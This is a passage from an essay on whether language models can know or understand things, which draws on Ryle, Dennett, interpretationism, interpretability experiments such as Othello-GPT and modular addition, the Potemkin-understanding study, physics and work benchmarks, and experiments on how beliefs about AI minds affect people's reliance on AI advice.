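Cappelen and Dever treat good answers as evidence of a mind. Ryle, who introduced the idea of a category mistake, thought that much of what we call mind consists in performing well. In *The Concept of Mind* he attacked the idea that acting intelligently means consulting a rule and then applying it. A person can consult a rule intelligently or stupidly, and if doing it intelligently meant consulting a further rule, nobody could ever begin. A chess player's knowledge of the game therefore lies in the moves she makes, avoids and criticises, and requires no hidden performance behind them.

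Ryle treated "know" and "believe" as words for dispositions. Knowing is being able to get things right, and believing is having certain tendencies. For example, a skater who believes that the ice is thin says so, skates carefully and warns other people. Ryle added that she also shudders, a tendency that chatbots lack.

This account is a problem for the argument that a model cannot know things because it only predicts tokens. Someone who argues this way may admit that the model's answers are good but say the knowledge behind them is missing. This resembles the mistake of Ryle's visitor, who saw all the colleges and then asked where the University was. Ryle would probably have said that this version of the objection is itself a category mistake.

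But Ryle would not have counted every fluent answer as knowledge. He noted that a parrot might squawk "Socrates is mortal" just after someone has stated the premises, and that a drunk might make a brilliant chess move by luck. To tell skill from luck, he asked whether the player would make the move again in the same situation, would applaud it in someone else's game, and could explain it, which are tests that a language model could also pass or fail.

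Goddu and colleagues would find more support in Ryle's remarks about clocks and circus seals. A good clock keeps time and a well-drilled seal performs its tricks perfectly, but Ryle credited the intelligence to the people responsible for them. He thought that an intelligent agent must apply standards to its own conduct and not merely conform to them. A map, like a clock, clearly doesn't do this. A coding agent that tests its program, finds a fault and repairs it seems to be applying a standard, although a defender of the clock comparison could say that its developers drilled it to do so. Ryle was writing about people and animals, so applying his account to machines involves some guesswork. But the account requires looking at what the particular machine can do, and it doesn't support a general ban on saying that machines know things.

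### The intentional stance

Daniel Dennett, who studied under Ryle, developed a related idea into a method of prediction he called the intentional stance. The method is to treat a thing as a rational agent, work out what it ought to believe and want given its situation and purpose, and predict that it will do whatever serves its goals. People routinely do this when they play against a chess program. They cannot follow its calculations, but they expect it to take an undefended queen because they assume it sees the opportunity and wants to win.

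According to interpretationism, a theory of what beliefs are, a system has beliefs and desires if and only if the hypothesis that it has them, and is rational, explains its behaviour well. Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, say that a good explanation is, roughly, one that is much simpler than its rivals and makes accurate predictions across a wide range of circumstances, including ones that never arise. A desire to reach the ground is not a good explanation of why an apple falls, because gravity is just as simple an explanation and predicts more. But saying that someone buys coffee because she wants it and believes that the shop sells it is far simpler than describing every cell in her body.

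Dennett denied that this turns beliefs into useful fictions. He held that the stance works because it picks out "real patterns", which someone who tracked only the physical details would miss.

### A name nobody had used before

Lederman and Mahowald use interpretationism to argue against what they call bibliotechnism, the view that a language model is a cultural technology, like a library or a printing press, with no beliefs of its own. This view implies that a model's words can refer to things only because people have already used words to refer to those things.

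The library view can explain new sentences without much difficulty. Suppose a simple program takes a sentence about Shakespeare's birth and swaps the name for another, producing "Barack Obama was born in 1564". The result is false, but it is meaningful because its words and structure come from people. New names are harder to explain. Lederman and Mahowald asked GPT-4 to choose a historical figure, make up an unrelated name for that person, and give true facts. It described "Marion Starlight", who wrote a pamphlet against the French monarchy, was involved in the Committee of Public Safety and was executed in the Thermidorian Reaction. The name seems to refer to Robespierre, although presumably nobody had ever used it for him. Lederman and Mahowald also describe a case in which a model draws a new picture with typed characters and names its parts, so even the things named would not have existed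 before.

A defender of the library view must find the human intentions behind such a name elsewhere. Lederman and Mahowald doubt that they come from the people who rated the model's outputs, because they expect that models without such training could do the task too. They also doubt that the designers' intentions matter, since one team might build a model as a chatbot and another might build the same model to measure how probable sentences are. There might be no user's intentions either, because a random text generator could produce the same prompt. The reader's intentions are the most promising candidate, but they do not distinguish GPT-4's text from the same words blown into sand by the wind. It is simpler to say that the model intends "Marion Starlight" to stand for Robespierre. This also predicts its other answers, such as that Starlight was born in Arras.

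The library view has another possible answer. "Committee of Public Safety" and "Thermidorian Reaction" are old expressions with borrowed reference, and together with the rest of the text they describe Robespierre. The training text contains many pseudonyms that come with descriptions, so the new name may get its reference from the old words around it. Lederman and Mahowald could object that this complicates the library view. To help decide between the two explanations, researchers could stop the model just after it says that Starlight was born in the 18th century and have it continue the text many times. If some continuations described Robespierre and others Mozart, the model probably had nobody in particular in mind when it first produced the name.

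Even if the argument works, its conclusion is modest. Let I be interpretationism and B the claim that models have beliefs. Then

P(B) = P(I) × P(B | I) + P(not-I) × P(B | not-I).

Suppose someone gives interpretationism a probability of 0.3, and thinks the probability that models have beliefs is 0.4 if interpretationism is true and 0.1 if it is false. Her overall probability that models have beliefs is then 0.19. If Marion Starlight raises the 0.4 to 0.8 and changes nothing else, her overall probability rises to 0.31. She now has more reason to think that models have beliefs, but she should still think it unlikely. Lederman and Mahowald also compare the beliefs in question to those of rabbits and spiders, and they leave open whether models understand language.

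### Too permissive and too coarse

Critics of interpretationism usually complain that it gives beliefs to too many things. Dennett accepted that his view was very liberal but thought its benefits justified this. DeVita disagrees in *How Should We Interpret Large Language Models?* (2026). Saying that a robot vacuum cleaner wants to find dust might predict its route, but DeVita thinks it would still be wrong about what is happening inside. DeVita instead proposes terms that avoid suggesting a human psychology. In a "K-state", a system takes a query, finds the relevant part of its stored information and produces a matching output. A "B-state" adds an estimate of certainty between 0 and 1. These terms are still at least as permissive as Dennett's, since an ordinary search engine has K-states.

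Chalmers adds the prefix "quasi-" to familiar words such as "belief". A system has a quasi-belief that p if we can interpret its behaviour as that of something that believes p, whether or not it really does. With this term, researchers can predict what a model will do without first agreeing on what belief is, but they cannot use it to find out whether models really believe things.

In *Three frameworks for AI mentality*, the Cambridge philosopher Henry Shevlin takes a position between denying models all mental states and accepting everything they say about themselves. He suggests that models may be "minimal cognitive agents", with beliefs, desires and intentions but perhaps little else. He excludes chess computers because their "beliefs" concern one game, while a model's cover nearly every subject that people write about, and the model can combine them to reach new conclusions. He also thinks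 that belief comes in degrees along several dimensions, such as sensitivity to evidence and emotional weight. For example, people with Capgras delusion insist that an impostor has replaced a relative, yet they often fail to draw the obvious consequences, and some philosophers place their state halfway between belief and imagination. If human states can be partly beliefs, a model's states could be too.

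Shevlin also distinguishes "deep" mental concepts, which require a particular inner mechanism, from "shallow" ones, which do not. Similarly, people say that aeroplanes fly, though not in the way birds do, but most would not say that submarines swim. Nausea is a deep concept, so a model's claim to feel sick is very probably false. Shevlin thinks belief is fairly shallow. People who say that models cannot know anything are in effect treating "know" as a deep concept, like "swim", and they need to explain what mechanism knowing requires. Shevlin allows that they might find one. Jerry Fodor, for example, held that having a belief means standing in a certain relation to an inner representation with a sentence-like structure.

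Paul has a different complaint, that theories based on behaviour are too coarse to separate different ways of knowing. Two systems might both answer the question about the ball and the box correctly, one by simulating the objects and the other by comparing phrases. An interpretationist would credit both with the same belief. The interpretationist could reply that the systems would behave differently in other circumstances, such as when someone rewords the question. This reply is good when such a difference exists, but if two systems behaved alike in every possible circumstance, the interpretationist would have to say that they know in the same way. Paul could disagree, because the distinction Paul draws between instrumental and worldly knowledge is partly about where a state came from.

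Budding (2025) considers the inner workings of language models and still concludes that they can know things. Budding uses Martin Davies's concept of tacit knowledge, the kind speakers have of grammatical rules they cannot state. Davies required causal systematicity, which means roughly that a single inner state must explain all the behaviour a rule covers. A table listing each case separately would not qualify, however well it performed. Davies denied that neural networks could meet his conditions, but Budding argues that some architectural features of language models meet them.

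Others doubt that examining a model's internal states can settle the matter by itself. Cappelen and Dever imagine discovering that neurons in the shape of Argentina light up whenever someone thinks about Aristotle. This would not show that the person was thinking about Argentina. Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, likewise argue that attempts to match a model's internal states to beliefs or desires are too fragile unless researchers ground them in behaviour. This is a reasonable warning about labelling internal states, but the states are still relevant, because researchers can change a state that has a plausible label and see whether the behaviour changes as they would expect from the label.

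### Understanding and consciousness

None of these arguments is meant to show that models are conscious, meaning that there is something it is like to be one. Cappelen and Dever leave consciousness out of their book because they find the topic too hard and doubt that the word refers to a single thing. Interpretationists do not think belief requires consciousness. Shevlin sets it aside because psychologists already study unconscious perception and attitudes in people.

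Searle, by contrast, thought that real understanding depends on consciousness. He compared three remarks: that he is thirsty, that his lawn is thirsty, and that a certain French sentence means "I am very thirsty". The first describes a conscious desire to drink, which is about something in its own right. The second is a metaphor. The French sentence has a real meaning, but gets it from the people who use it. Emma Borg puts language models' outputs in the same class as the French sentence. Borg accepts that the outputs are meaningful, but says that the models are not conscious and have no intentionality of their own, so it may make no sense to say that they understand. Borg's argument depends on the models' lack of intentionality, whereas Searle made consciousness a condition of intentionality itself.

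A person in dreamless sleep still knows that Vienna is the capital of Austria, which is an obvious difficulty for Searle. He answered that an unconscious state counts as mental only if it could in principle become conscious, and the sleeper can wake up and think about Vienna. But this assumes that a state which could never become conscious cannot be knowledge, which Dennett and Ryle would dispute. Someone who follows Searle also needs to show that language models are not conscious, and testing how well they answer questions would not settle whether they are.

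## Evidence from inside models and from tests of performance

Several of the arguments so far depend on what a trained network contains. Hattiangadi and Schoubye hold that nothing in a model amounts to a concept of a bat, and Bender and Koller assume that a learner without meaning can only memorise. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability investigate such claims directly. They record the numbers that pass through a network, look for patterns that represent something, and alter those patterns to see whether the output changes.

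In *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, Beckmann and Queloz (2025) use this research to argue that models do more than tally which words follow which. They treat understanding as grasping connections and distinguish three grades. Conceptual understanding connects different descriptions of the same thing. State-of-the-world understanding connects different things through facts and sometimes tracks changes in those facts. Principled understanding connects many facts through a rule that generates them.

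### A concept: the Golden Gate Bridge

A model will predict text better if it treats the name "Golden Gate Bridge", the description "the orange bridge in San Francisco", and the Japanese versions of both as referring to the same thing. Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic looked for signs of this in Claude 3 Sonnet, a model from 2024. Models appear to store more features in a layer than the layer has neurons, so looking at single neurons reveals little. The researchers trained a second network, called a sparse autoencoder, to re-express a layer's activity as a combination of a few features drawn from millions. One of these features became active when the model processed mentions of the bridge in various languages or pictures of it. The feature reached its highest values only for that bridge, so it did not represent bridges or famous landmarks in general.

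A match like this could still be a by-product of the method, since autoencoders sometimes pick up statistical artefacts. The researchers tested the feature by holding it at ten times its normal maximum. Claude normally said it had no physical form when asked, but now it answered "I am the Golden Gate Bridge" and described its orange colour and suspension cables. It also kept bringing other conversations back to the bridge.

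The answer is absurd, but it is what we would expect if the feature stood for that particular bridge and helped determine the model's output. Ten times the maximum is far outside normal operation, so the experiment shows what the feature can do more clearly than what it does in an ordinary conversation. Even so, an internal state performs some of the functions that concepts perform in people if it responds to one thing under many descriptions and changing it changes the output.

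### A state of the world: the Othello board

In the board game Othello, a move flips any of the opponent's discs that it traps in a line between two of the player's own, so a list of moves does not record the current colour of each disc. Yildirim and Paul relied on Othello-GPT, a small language model trained only on such lists. It learned to produce moves that were nearly always legal, even after an opening that was absent from its training data. Li and colleagues had removed every game that began with that opening, about a quarter of the game tree.

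To find out whether the network tracked the board, researchers trained probes to read the state of each square from its activations. A linear probe treats the activations as a vector x and computes

score = w · x + b,

where training sets w and b so that the score is positive when the square is in a given state and negative when it is not. Linear probes for black and white discs did badly. More complicated probes got the error rate down to 1.7%, but this left room for doubt, because a clever enough probe might work out the board for itself. Nanda and colleagues then tried linear probes for "mine" and "yours" in place of "black" and "white", and these were almost perfectly accurate. The network had represented the board from the point of view of whoever was about to move.

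The researchers also flipped a disc on the board represented in the network's activations, and the network then produced moves that were legal on the altered board but not on the real one.

Goddu, Noë and Thompson could answer that a map also preserves the layout of a town, and that erasing a bridge from the map would change the route its reader takes. Othello-GPT uses its own map, but so does a sat-nav, so this does not show that it knows anything. But engineers gave the sat-nav its map, while Othello-GPT developed its representation of the board from sequences of symbols alone, which it should not have been able to do if a learner of pure form could only memorise.

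Beckmann and Queloz are cautious about generalizing the result. Othello has 64 squares and no hidden information, so tracking its board falls far short of the worldly knowledge that Yildirim and Paul describe. Near the end of a game, the network also seems to rely less on tracking the board and more on shortcuts that take less computation.

### A principle: adding on a circle

The clearest example of a network finding a principle comes from modular addition, which works like adding hours on a clock. On a clock with 113 hours, 55 + 71 gives 13, the remainder when 126 is divided by 113. Nanda and colleagues trained a one-layer network on a portion of such sums. It soon got every training sum right but did badly on the rest, like a student who had memorised the answers. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, its accuracy on the rest rose to nearly 100%.

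By then, the network had learned to treat numbers as angles. At frequency k, the number a corresponds to an angle of 2πka/113. The network combined the angles for a and b using the identities taught in trigonometry, such as

cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y,

and in effect gave each possible answer c the score

score(c) = Σ cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113),

summed over five frequencies. For 55 + 71, the answer 13 makes a + b − c equal to 113, so every cosine is 1. A single slow frequency would be too imprecise, because at k = 1 the wrong answer 14 scores about 0.998. At k = 50 it would score about −0.94, but other wrong answers would then come close to 1. Only the right answer scores well at every frequency.

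The researchers switched off parts of the network at different points in training. They disabled the circuit for angles to measure how well memorised answers did on their own, then disabled everything else to measure the circuit. They found that the circuit had formed gradually, well before accuracy on new sums jumped. The jump came when training removed the memorised answers, because training penalised large weights and the circuit incurred a smaller penalty than memorisation did.

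The network began as Chen and colleagues' imaginary program LOOK-UP and ended as something like their EQUATION. This is good evidence that training on prediction can produce more than a table of remembered cases. Calling the result "principled understanding" is harder to justify, since the network can use its rule only for sums of this kind. The network is also tiny and was built for the experiment, although researchers have found related mechanisms for ordinary addition in large models.

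### Many mechanisms at once

Large models seldom use only one mechanism for a task. When Claude 3.5 adds 36 and 59, one mechanism estimates that the sum is around 92, while others compute that it ends in 5 and that its last two digits are 95. The model combines these partial results to get 95. A person who learned addition at school would instead add 6 and 9, carry the 1, and use the same procedure for any other pair of numbers.

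Beckmann and Queloz call the mechanisms inside a model a "motley mix", in which some implement general rules, some are rough shortcuts, and others reproduce memorised text. These mechanisms run in parallel with little central control, and a poor one can override a good one. For example, researchers found a circuit that correctly follows the form of a syllogism. But a model is less likely to accept a valid argument that apples are institutions than an equally valid one that apples are fruits, because other mechanisms respond to how plausible the sentences are.

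Merullo and colleagues separated some of these mechanisms by removing the parts of a model that matter only for particular inputs and keeping the parts that matter for many. The model became worse at reciting text and answering factual questions from memory, but it largely kept its ability to reason logically and to answer questions about a text in front of it.

People also use shortcuts and tend to accept a bad argument if they like its conclusion. Beckmann and Queloz think the difference is that people can override their shortcuts and look for a few principles that explain a great deal, as scientists do, though it is debatable how often people do this. An experienced carpenter may draw on hundreds of small cues and be unable to name a principle behind them, yet few would deny that she understands wood. *Why We Care About Understanding* (2026) treats understanding as a kind of compression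 that helps with prediction, and it counts tacit and embodied models as well as explicit ones, so its account allows for her case. A preference for one principle over many cues therefore looks more like a mark of scientific understanding than a requirement for understanding in general.

Beckmann and Queloz conclude, more modestly, that this mixture of general rules and shortcuts is compatible with saying that models understand, but gives users less reason to trust them. Users cannot tell from a run of correct answers whether a general rule or a collection of shortcuts produced them, and shortcuts are likely to fail when the question changes.

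### Potemkin understanding

The most discussed evidence of such failures is *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025), named after the fake villages that Grigory Potemkin supposedly built to impress Catherine the Great. In one example, GPT-4o correctly explained the ABAB rhyme scheme, failed to complete a poem in that scheme, and then correctly said that its own lines did not rhyme. Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues think no human would give this combination of answers.

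Their argument begins with why exams work for people. An interpretation of a concept is a function f that says, of each possible example, whether the concept applies to it. Let f* be the correct interpretation. People misunderstand concepts in a limited number of ways. Someone who thinks that the lines of a haiku have 5, 8 and 5 syllables will get every haiku wrong in the same manner. An examiner can therefore use a small set of questions S, which Mancoridis and colleagues call a keystone, such that for every interpretation f that a person might have,

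if f(x) = f*(x) for all x in S, then f = f*.

A model may interpret a concept in a way that no person does. It could then answer every question in S correctly even though its interpretation, f, differs from the correct one, f*, and the exam would not show that it understood the concept.

The study used definitions as the keystone. Seven models defined 32 concepts from literature, game theory and the psychology of bias, and 94.2% of the definitions were correct. The researchers then tested whether models that had defined a concept correctly could also use it.

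| Task | Example | Wrong answers, all models | Lowest and highest for one model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classify | Say whether two words form a slant rhyme | about 28% | about 24% to 33% |
| Generate | Invent a game in which a given player has a strictly dominant strategy | 40% | 23% to 62% |
| Edit | Supply the missing part of a haiku | 40% | 29% to 52% |

Guessing would give 50% wrong answers on the classification task, so Mancoridis and colleagues doubled the measured error rate, making 1 equivalent to chance performance, and reported the result as 0.55. A critical post, *Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, halves all three published rates to undo the doubling, but only the classification rate had been doubled.

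The post's other criticisms are stronger. Plenty of students memorise definitions that they cannot apply, so a correct definition is a poor keystone even for people. The researchers gave no human group the same tasks, and some of the tasks may be hard for anyone. A person can define iambic pentameter and still write a line that doesn't scan. Mancoridis and colleagues partly answer the first criticism with a simulation in which a model also had to classify several examples correctly to pass the keystone. Performance on further examples was only modestly better under this stricter test. Rhymes and syllables may also be especially hard for models, which process tokens instead of sounds, but that would not explain the errors in game theory.

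The researchers also asked models to judge examples the models had produced. GPT-4o contradicted itself about 32% of the time, while o3-mini, a model trained to reason before answering, did so less than 2% of the time. In another test, models wrote questions related to ones they had answered correctly, answered them, and graded the answers. Claude correctly answered that two people whose great-grandfathers were brothers are third cousins, but then marked the answer wrong. Overall, the grades differed from what they should have been in about 31% of cases. Mancoridis and colleagues call this a lower bound on misunderstanding, because a model may also approve its own mistakes. But some of the disagreements may be slips unrelated to the concept, so the figure could also be too high.

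The models in the study are all old now, but later work using different tests has found similar gaps. *TempoBench* (2025) asked models to trace a system's behaviour step by step and to identify the conditions that caused a given outcome. Every leading model got more than 75% of the steps right, but identifying causes was harder. Models without extended reasoning found about 94% of the real causes, but less than half of what they listed was relevant. Models with extended reasoning listed fewer irrelevant conditions but missed almost half of the real causes. *Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success* (2026) describes a model that correctly identified what was making a training process unstable but proposed fixes that did not work.

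Some of these gaps disappear when a model has tools. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a model may write down the right algorithm and then fail to follow it, but an assistant system can pass the algorithm to an interpreter, which runs it correctly. As in the Moon example, whether this counts as applying knowledge depends on whether the question is about the model or the whole system.

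### Physics calculations and professional work

Good scores on published tests may reflect memorization. For example, GPT-4 did at least as well as people on a set of tests of the ability to track what others believe, but Keller and Eisenmann point out that the tests were probably in its training data. On newly written tests, GPT-4 scored about 10 percentage points lower than people.

*TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) avoided this problem by collecting 50 physics problems whose answers nobody had published. Most were variations on recent research. One problem is to redo in four dimensions a black hole calculation that an earlier paper had done in five. Adapting the calculation took one of that paper's authors about a day and would have taken other experts several days. The answers are numbers that an agent could not easily guess.

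GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model working as an agent with web search and the ability to run programs, solved 49 of the 50 problems at an average cost of less than $3 each. It initially appeared to have made several more mistakes, but the physicists who had set the problems rechecked their own solutions and found subtle errors. Astra's answers agreed with the corrected solutions. Claude Opus 5.5 solved 46 of the problems. A year and a half earlier, models had failed to solve most of the research-level problems in *Theoretical Physics Benchmark (TPBench)* (2025).

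The one problem Astra got wrong was to find a differential equation that produces a given curve. No other agent solved it either, and the intended solution depends partly on playing with the wording of the question.

Memory of the literature clearly contributed to this result, because Astra still solved 46 problems without web search, and many of those require formulas from specialist papers. But solving the problems took more than recalling formulas. On the black hole problem, two weaker agents found the right paper and used its five-dimensional formulas unchanged, while Astra made the necessary changes. The weaker agents' mistake is much like defining a concept correctly and then misapplying it. Chandra and colleagues ran each agent only once on each problem, and some of the experts had used AI tools to work out their solutions, so small differences in the scores mean little. Even so, an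 error rate anywhere near those in the Potemkin study would be very hard to reconcile with 49 correct answers out of 50.

Models do worse when nobody has turned the work into a well-defined question. *How close is AI to taking my job*, an article by Epoch AI, which studies AI progress, argues that benchmarks seem to be running into the same bottlenecks and recommends also testing AI on tasks people regularly do at work.

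Tests built on professional work have produced low scores. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 matched or beat paid professionals on 15.8% of freelance projects in fields such as architecture and video. The best agent scored 2.5% when the test began. The same model fully solved only 3% of the tasks in another test, according to The Decoder's *New benchmark exposes how badly AI struggles with real knowledge work*. Weaker models on that test missed files or produced unusable results. Stronger ones met the obvious requirements but missed details that a reader could find only by comparing several sources, which makes their mistakes harder to notice.

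The results from physics and from professional work are compatible. Chandra and colleagues stress that a physicist must also choose a worthwhile question and change direction when it proves too hard, and in their experience agents are not good at this. But falling short of a paid professional is weak evidence that a model does not understand the work. Many people who understand an architect's plans could not draw them up to a client's satisfaction. These tests best measure how much of a job someone can hand over to a model.

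### What the evidence can settle

Such findings can refute claims about what models lack. The experiments with Othello and modular addition are counterexamples to the claim that a language model can only count word sequences, or that training on symbols can never produce a representation of what the symbols describe. Anyone who says that models can recite physics but not apply it has to account for the results from *TheoPhysEval*.

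Claims of this kind can go out of date quickly. Beckmann and Queloz cite models' weakness on the ARC puzzles, which require working out an unfamiliar rule from a few examples, as a sign that models do not readily discover new principles after training. The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors* reports that in spring 2026 leading models still scored below 1% on the latest version, an interactive game called ARC-AGI-3. By September, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reported a score of 99.9%.

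Even a perfect score doesn't show how a model reached its answers. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) still puts quotation marks around "reasoning", even though an OpenAI model had solved a famous open problem in mathematics that May. Interpretability research can reduce or confirm this doubt about the process. How much of the right process a model needs depends on the definition of understanding. Freeborn accepts models that fall short of scientific understanding, while someone who insists on a few unifying principles would count the motley mix against them.

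No experiment described here could refute the category-error objection, because for Goddu and colleagues even a language model that solved every problem in physics would only be a better map.

If it is a category error to say that a model knows something, no experiment could show that one does. This is not a fault in the objection itself, since no experiment could show that the number two is blue either. But numbers have no colour because a coloured thing has to reflect, transmit or give off light, and a number cannot do any of these. A critic of models needs a similar explanation, and most candidates make the evidence relevant again. If knowing requires an internal state that tracks the facts and guides behaviour, researchers can look for one. If it requires checking claims against the world, they can see whether an agent does so. A requirement that only living things could meet would make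 the evidence irrelevant, but the critic would have to argue for it.

The critic must also explain why performance should count as evidence of understanding in people but not in machines. People ordinarily decide whether a student understands haiku by asking her to define or write one. Mancoridis and colleagues give good reason to be wary of judging models this way, since models may misunderstand things in ways people do not. But that is an empirical claim, and the reason would no longer apply if a model's errors turned out to follow the human pattern.

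Being immune to evidence also prevents the critic from using evidence in support. Let C be the claim that "know" can never apply to a language model, and let S be a model's success on some test. Then

P(C) = P(S) × P(C | S) + P(not-S) × P(C | not-S).

If success would not change the probability of C, the equation implies that failure would not change it either, provided that both outcomes are possible. So anyone who dismisses the physics results as irrelevant to whether models know things cannot cite the Potemkin study as evidence that they do not. For the same reason, C does not indicate how often a model will be wrong, and a person deciding how carefully to check its work has to find that out another way.

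Suppose a machine were organised like a human brain, cell for cell, learned about the world through a body and behaved as people do. If no fact about organisation, history or behaviour could ever count against the category-error objection, this machine would know nothing, which is very hard to believe. Searle avoided the problem by allowing that a machine with the brain's causal powers could think. Goddu and colleagues could avoid it by saying that the imagined machine would have needs and a life of its own. Either answer concedes that some facts about a machine are relevant, so the dispute is then over which facts those are and whether they are true of language models.

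Evidence can also lead people to change a concept. "Atom" comes from a Greek word for something that cannot be cut, and a nineteenth-century chemist might have said that a divisible atom was a contradiction in terms. When physicists found that atoms have parts, they kept the word and dropped the requirement, because the concept still explained nearly everything else chemists had used it to explain. They could instead have reserved "atom" for whatever turned out to be indivisible. Experiments on language models could give people a similar reason to change the concept of knowing, if machines turned out to have most of what people use that concept to explain in one another.

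## Two experiments on beliefs about AI minds and willingness to take advice

The practical warning about language models is that people who believe a model knows things check its output less. This is a claim about people, so models' test scores and interpretability research cannot confirm or refute it. Two groups of psychologists have tested parts of it, one by measuring people's beliefs about models and the other by trying to change those beliefs.

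### Advice under ChatGPT's name

Colombatto, Birch and Fleming (2025), in *The influence of mental state attributions on trust in large language models*, asked 410 American adults which of two countries had the larger or smaller population. A participant might choose Colombia over Germany, see that ChatGPT had chosen Germany, and then could switch or keep their first answer. Each participant did this 40 times.

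The advice attributed to ChatGPT actually came from people who had answered the same questions earlier, which let the researchers fully control its accuracy and format.

Before or after this task, participants rated ChatGPT's capacity for 20 mental states on a scale from 1 to 100. Ten concerned intelligence, including "knowing", memory, reasoning, planning and deciding. The other ten concerned experience, including fear, guilt and happiness. The average rating was 59 for intelligence and 12 for experience. When asked separately whether ChatGPT had conscious experiences, 43% of participants gave the lowest possible answer.

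When the advice conflicted with their first answer, participants switched 58% of the time. Those who rated ChatGPT's intelligence higher switched more often, by roughly 8 percentage points for every 25 points of rating, or about one standard deviation (regression coefficient 0.31). Those who gave it higher ratings for experience switched less often, though the size of this effect is very uncertain (coefficient −1.04, 95% confidence interval −2.04 to −0.04). Colombatto and colleagues suggest that people may expect an emotional system to be volatile or biased, and so a poor source of facts.

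People who thought ChatGPT more likely to be conscious did not take more of its advice. The correlation was −0.10, and the data were about 50 times more probable if there was no correlation than if there was a positive one. They did, however, say they trusted ChatGPT's advice more in general (r = 0.25). A survey that asked only about trust would have suggested that belief in machine consciousness makes people rely more on ChatGPT's advice.

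The result for intelligence fits the practical warning better. But the main analysis combined all ten intelligence ratings, so it does not isolate the effect of "knowing". Someone who thinks ChatGPT has a good memory but knows nothing, as one might say of an encyclopedia, could still give it a fairly high overall score.

### Whether the participants relied too much

Switching answers did not make participants more accurate, because the advice was right only 62.5% of the time, about as often as they were. They got 62.7% of their first answers right and 63.1% of their final ones, a difference well within what chance would produce.

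Since each question had two options, one side had to be right whenever participant and advice disagreed. Let a be the share of all questions on which only the participant was right, and b the share on which only the advice was right. They disagreed on 38.6% of questions, so

a + b = 0.386 and a − b = 0.627 − 0.625 = 0.002.

Both a and b are therefore about 0.19, so when the participant and the advice disagreed, they were equally likely to be right. Always switching would have worked about as well as never switching. Roughly half of the switches replaced a right answer with a wrong one, which is over-reliance as defined earlier, but refusing to switch would have been under-reliance just as often.

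It is harder to say whether the participants were unreasonable. They believed the advice came from ChatGPT, and the real ChatGPT would very probably have beaten most people at comparing the populations of countries. A participant who switched because "ChatGPT knows this sort of thing" was reasoning sensibly, though the advice was falsely labelled. So the experiment shows that people who attribute more intelligence to ChatGPT rely more on advice they think it gave, but not that they rely on it more than the real ChatGPT's accuracy would justify.

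Participants also did not grow warier, switching 57% of the time in the first half of the task and 60% in the second. Those who happened to receive more accurate advice neither accepted more of it nor rated ChatGPT as more intelligent. But the task gave no feedback on which answers were right, so participants could detect bad advice only from their own modest knowledge. People at work often lack feedback too, which makes the result a little worrying. Still, Colombatto and colleagues did not design the task to detect whether people learn from a system's mistakes, and 40 quick questions with nothing at stake are a weak test of that.

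### Machines, tools and companions

To find out whether beliefs about models affect reliance, researchers have to change the beliefs. For *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute*, Chen, Dharmasiri and colleagues (2025) did this in November 2024 by randomly assigning 470 American adults with little knowledge of AI to watch one of three short videos or none. (This is a different team from the Chen and colleagues who imagined LOOK-UP and EQUATION.)

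The videos were each under five minutes long and shared much of their content, including an account of how models learn from large amounts of text. They differed mainly in one part, which drew on Dennett's three ways of explaining behaviour, including the intentional stance. In the "machines" video, the narrator explained how a model predicts the next word and why the same input can lead to different outputs. In the "tools" video, he listed uses for models and gave tips on writing requests. The "companions" video showed the model as a robot, and the narrator compared talking to it with talking to "a close friend who truly cares about you".

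Participants then rated models on 40 mental capacities, from 1 to 7. People who had watched the companions video rated cognitive capacities, such as knowing and remembering, at 5.00 on average, compared with 4.47 in the other groups. They also rated emotional capacities higher, at 2.15 compared with 1.62. The difference remained when the researchers left out the five capacities the video had referred to. The machines and tools videos did not noticeably lower the ratings compared with no video, so teaching people about next-word prediction did not persuade them that models know less.

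Chen and colleagues used statistical analysis to group the capacities by their ratings. "Knowing things" fell in the cognitive group with "doing computations", while "holding beliefs" fell in the emotional group with "being self-aware". Participants rated the cognitive group far higher than the emotional one. Since knowledge on the traditional analysis requires belief, these participants were probably using "know" in the weaker sense that requires only right answers. If so, many people who say that a model knows things are not making the mistake that the objectors have in mind.

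The first study also asked participants how far they trusted models' results. The companions group averaged 4.31 out of 7 and the tools group 4.77, with the other two groups in between. So the companions video, which led people to attribute the most knowledge to models, left them reporting less trust than the tools video did. This counts somewhat against the view that attributing a mind to a model leads people to trust what it produces, although Colombatto and colleagues' results suggest that stated trust may not match behaviour.

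### What the videos did to reliance

In August 2025, Chen and colleagues ran a second study with 604 new participants who seldom used language models. Some participants first watched a video, and others did not. Each then answered eight hard factual questions, such as whether a cockroach or a moon jellyfish went to space first, with the help of Theta, a fictional assistant whose answers the researchers had prepared. Half of Theta's answers were wrong. Half also contradicted themselves, and this was equally likely for right and wrong answers. For example, Theta answered that people can scuba dive at the sunken city of Port Royal, then that diving there is completely banned, and then recommended guided dives.

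The researchers measured reliance by how often participants' answers agreed with Theta's.

| Video | Agreement with Theta | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| None | 75.8% | 71.5% to 80.5% |
| Machines | 75.1% | 69.6% to 79.9% |
| Tools | 74.4% | 68.9% to 79.3% |
| Companions | 76.6% | 71.3% to 81.1% |

The companions video again raised the capacities people attributed to models, but the four groups relied on Theta about equally. The small differences in the table could easily be due to chance (p = 0.487).

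Contradictions had a much larger effect. Participants agreed with 85% of Theta's consistent answers and 62% of its inconsistent ones. When an answer was inconsistent, they spent about 77 seconds on the question, compared with 57 seconds otherwise, and were twice as likely to write a follow-up question. Many people evidently noticed the contradictions without a special warning.

The machines video made this difference larger. People who had watched it agreed with 87% of consistent answers but only 57% of inconsistent ones, while the other three groups agreed with about 64% of the inconsistent ones. A contradiction cut the odds of agreement by about 65% among people who had seen no video and by about 81% among those who had seen the machines video. Because the machines group agreed with consistent answers slightly more often than the other groups did, the video seems to have made people more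 discriminating rather than more suspicious of Theta in general.

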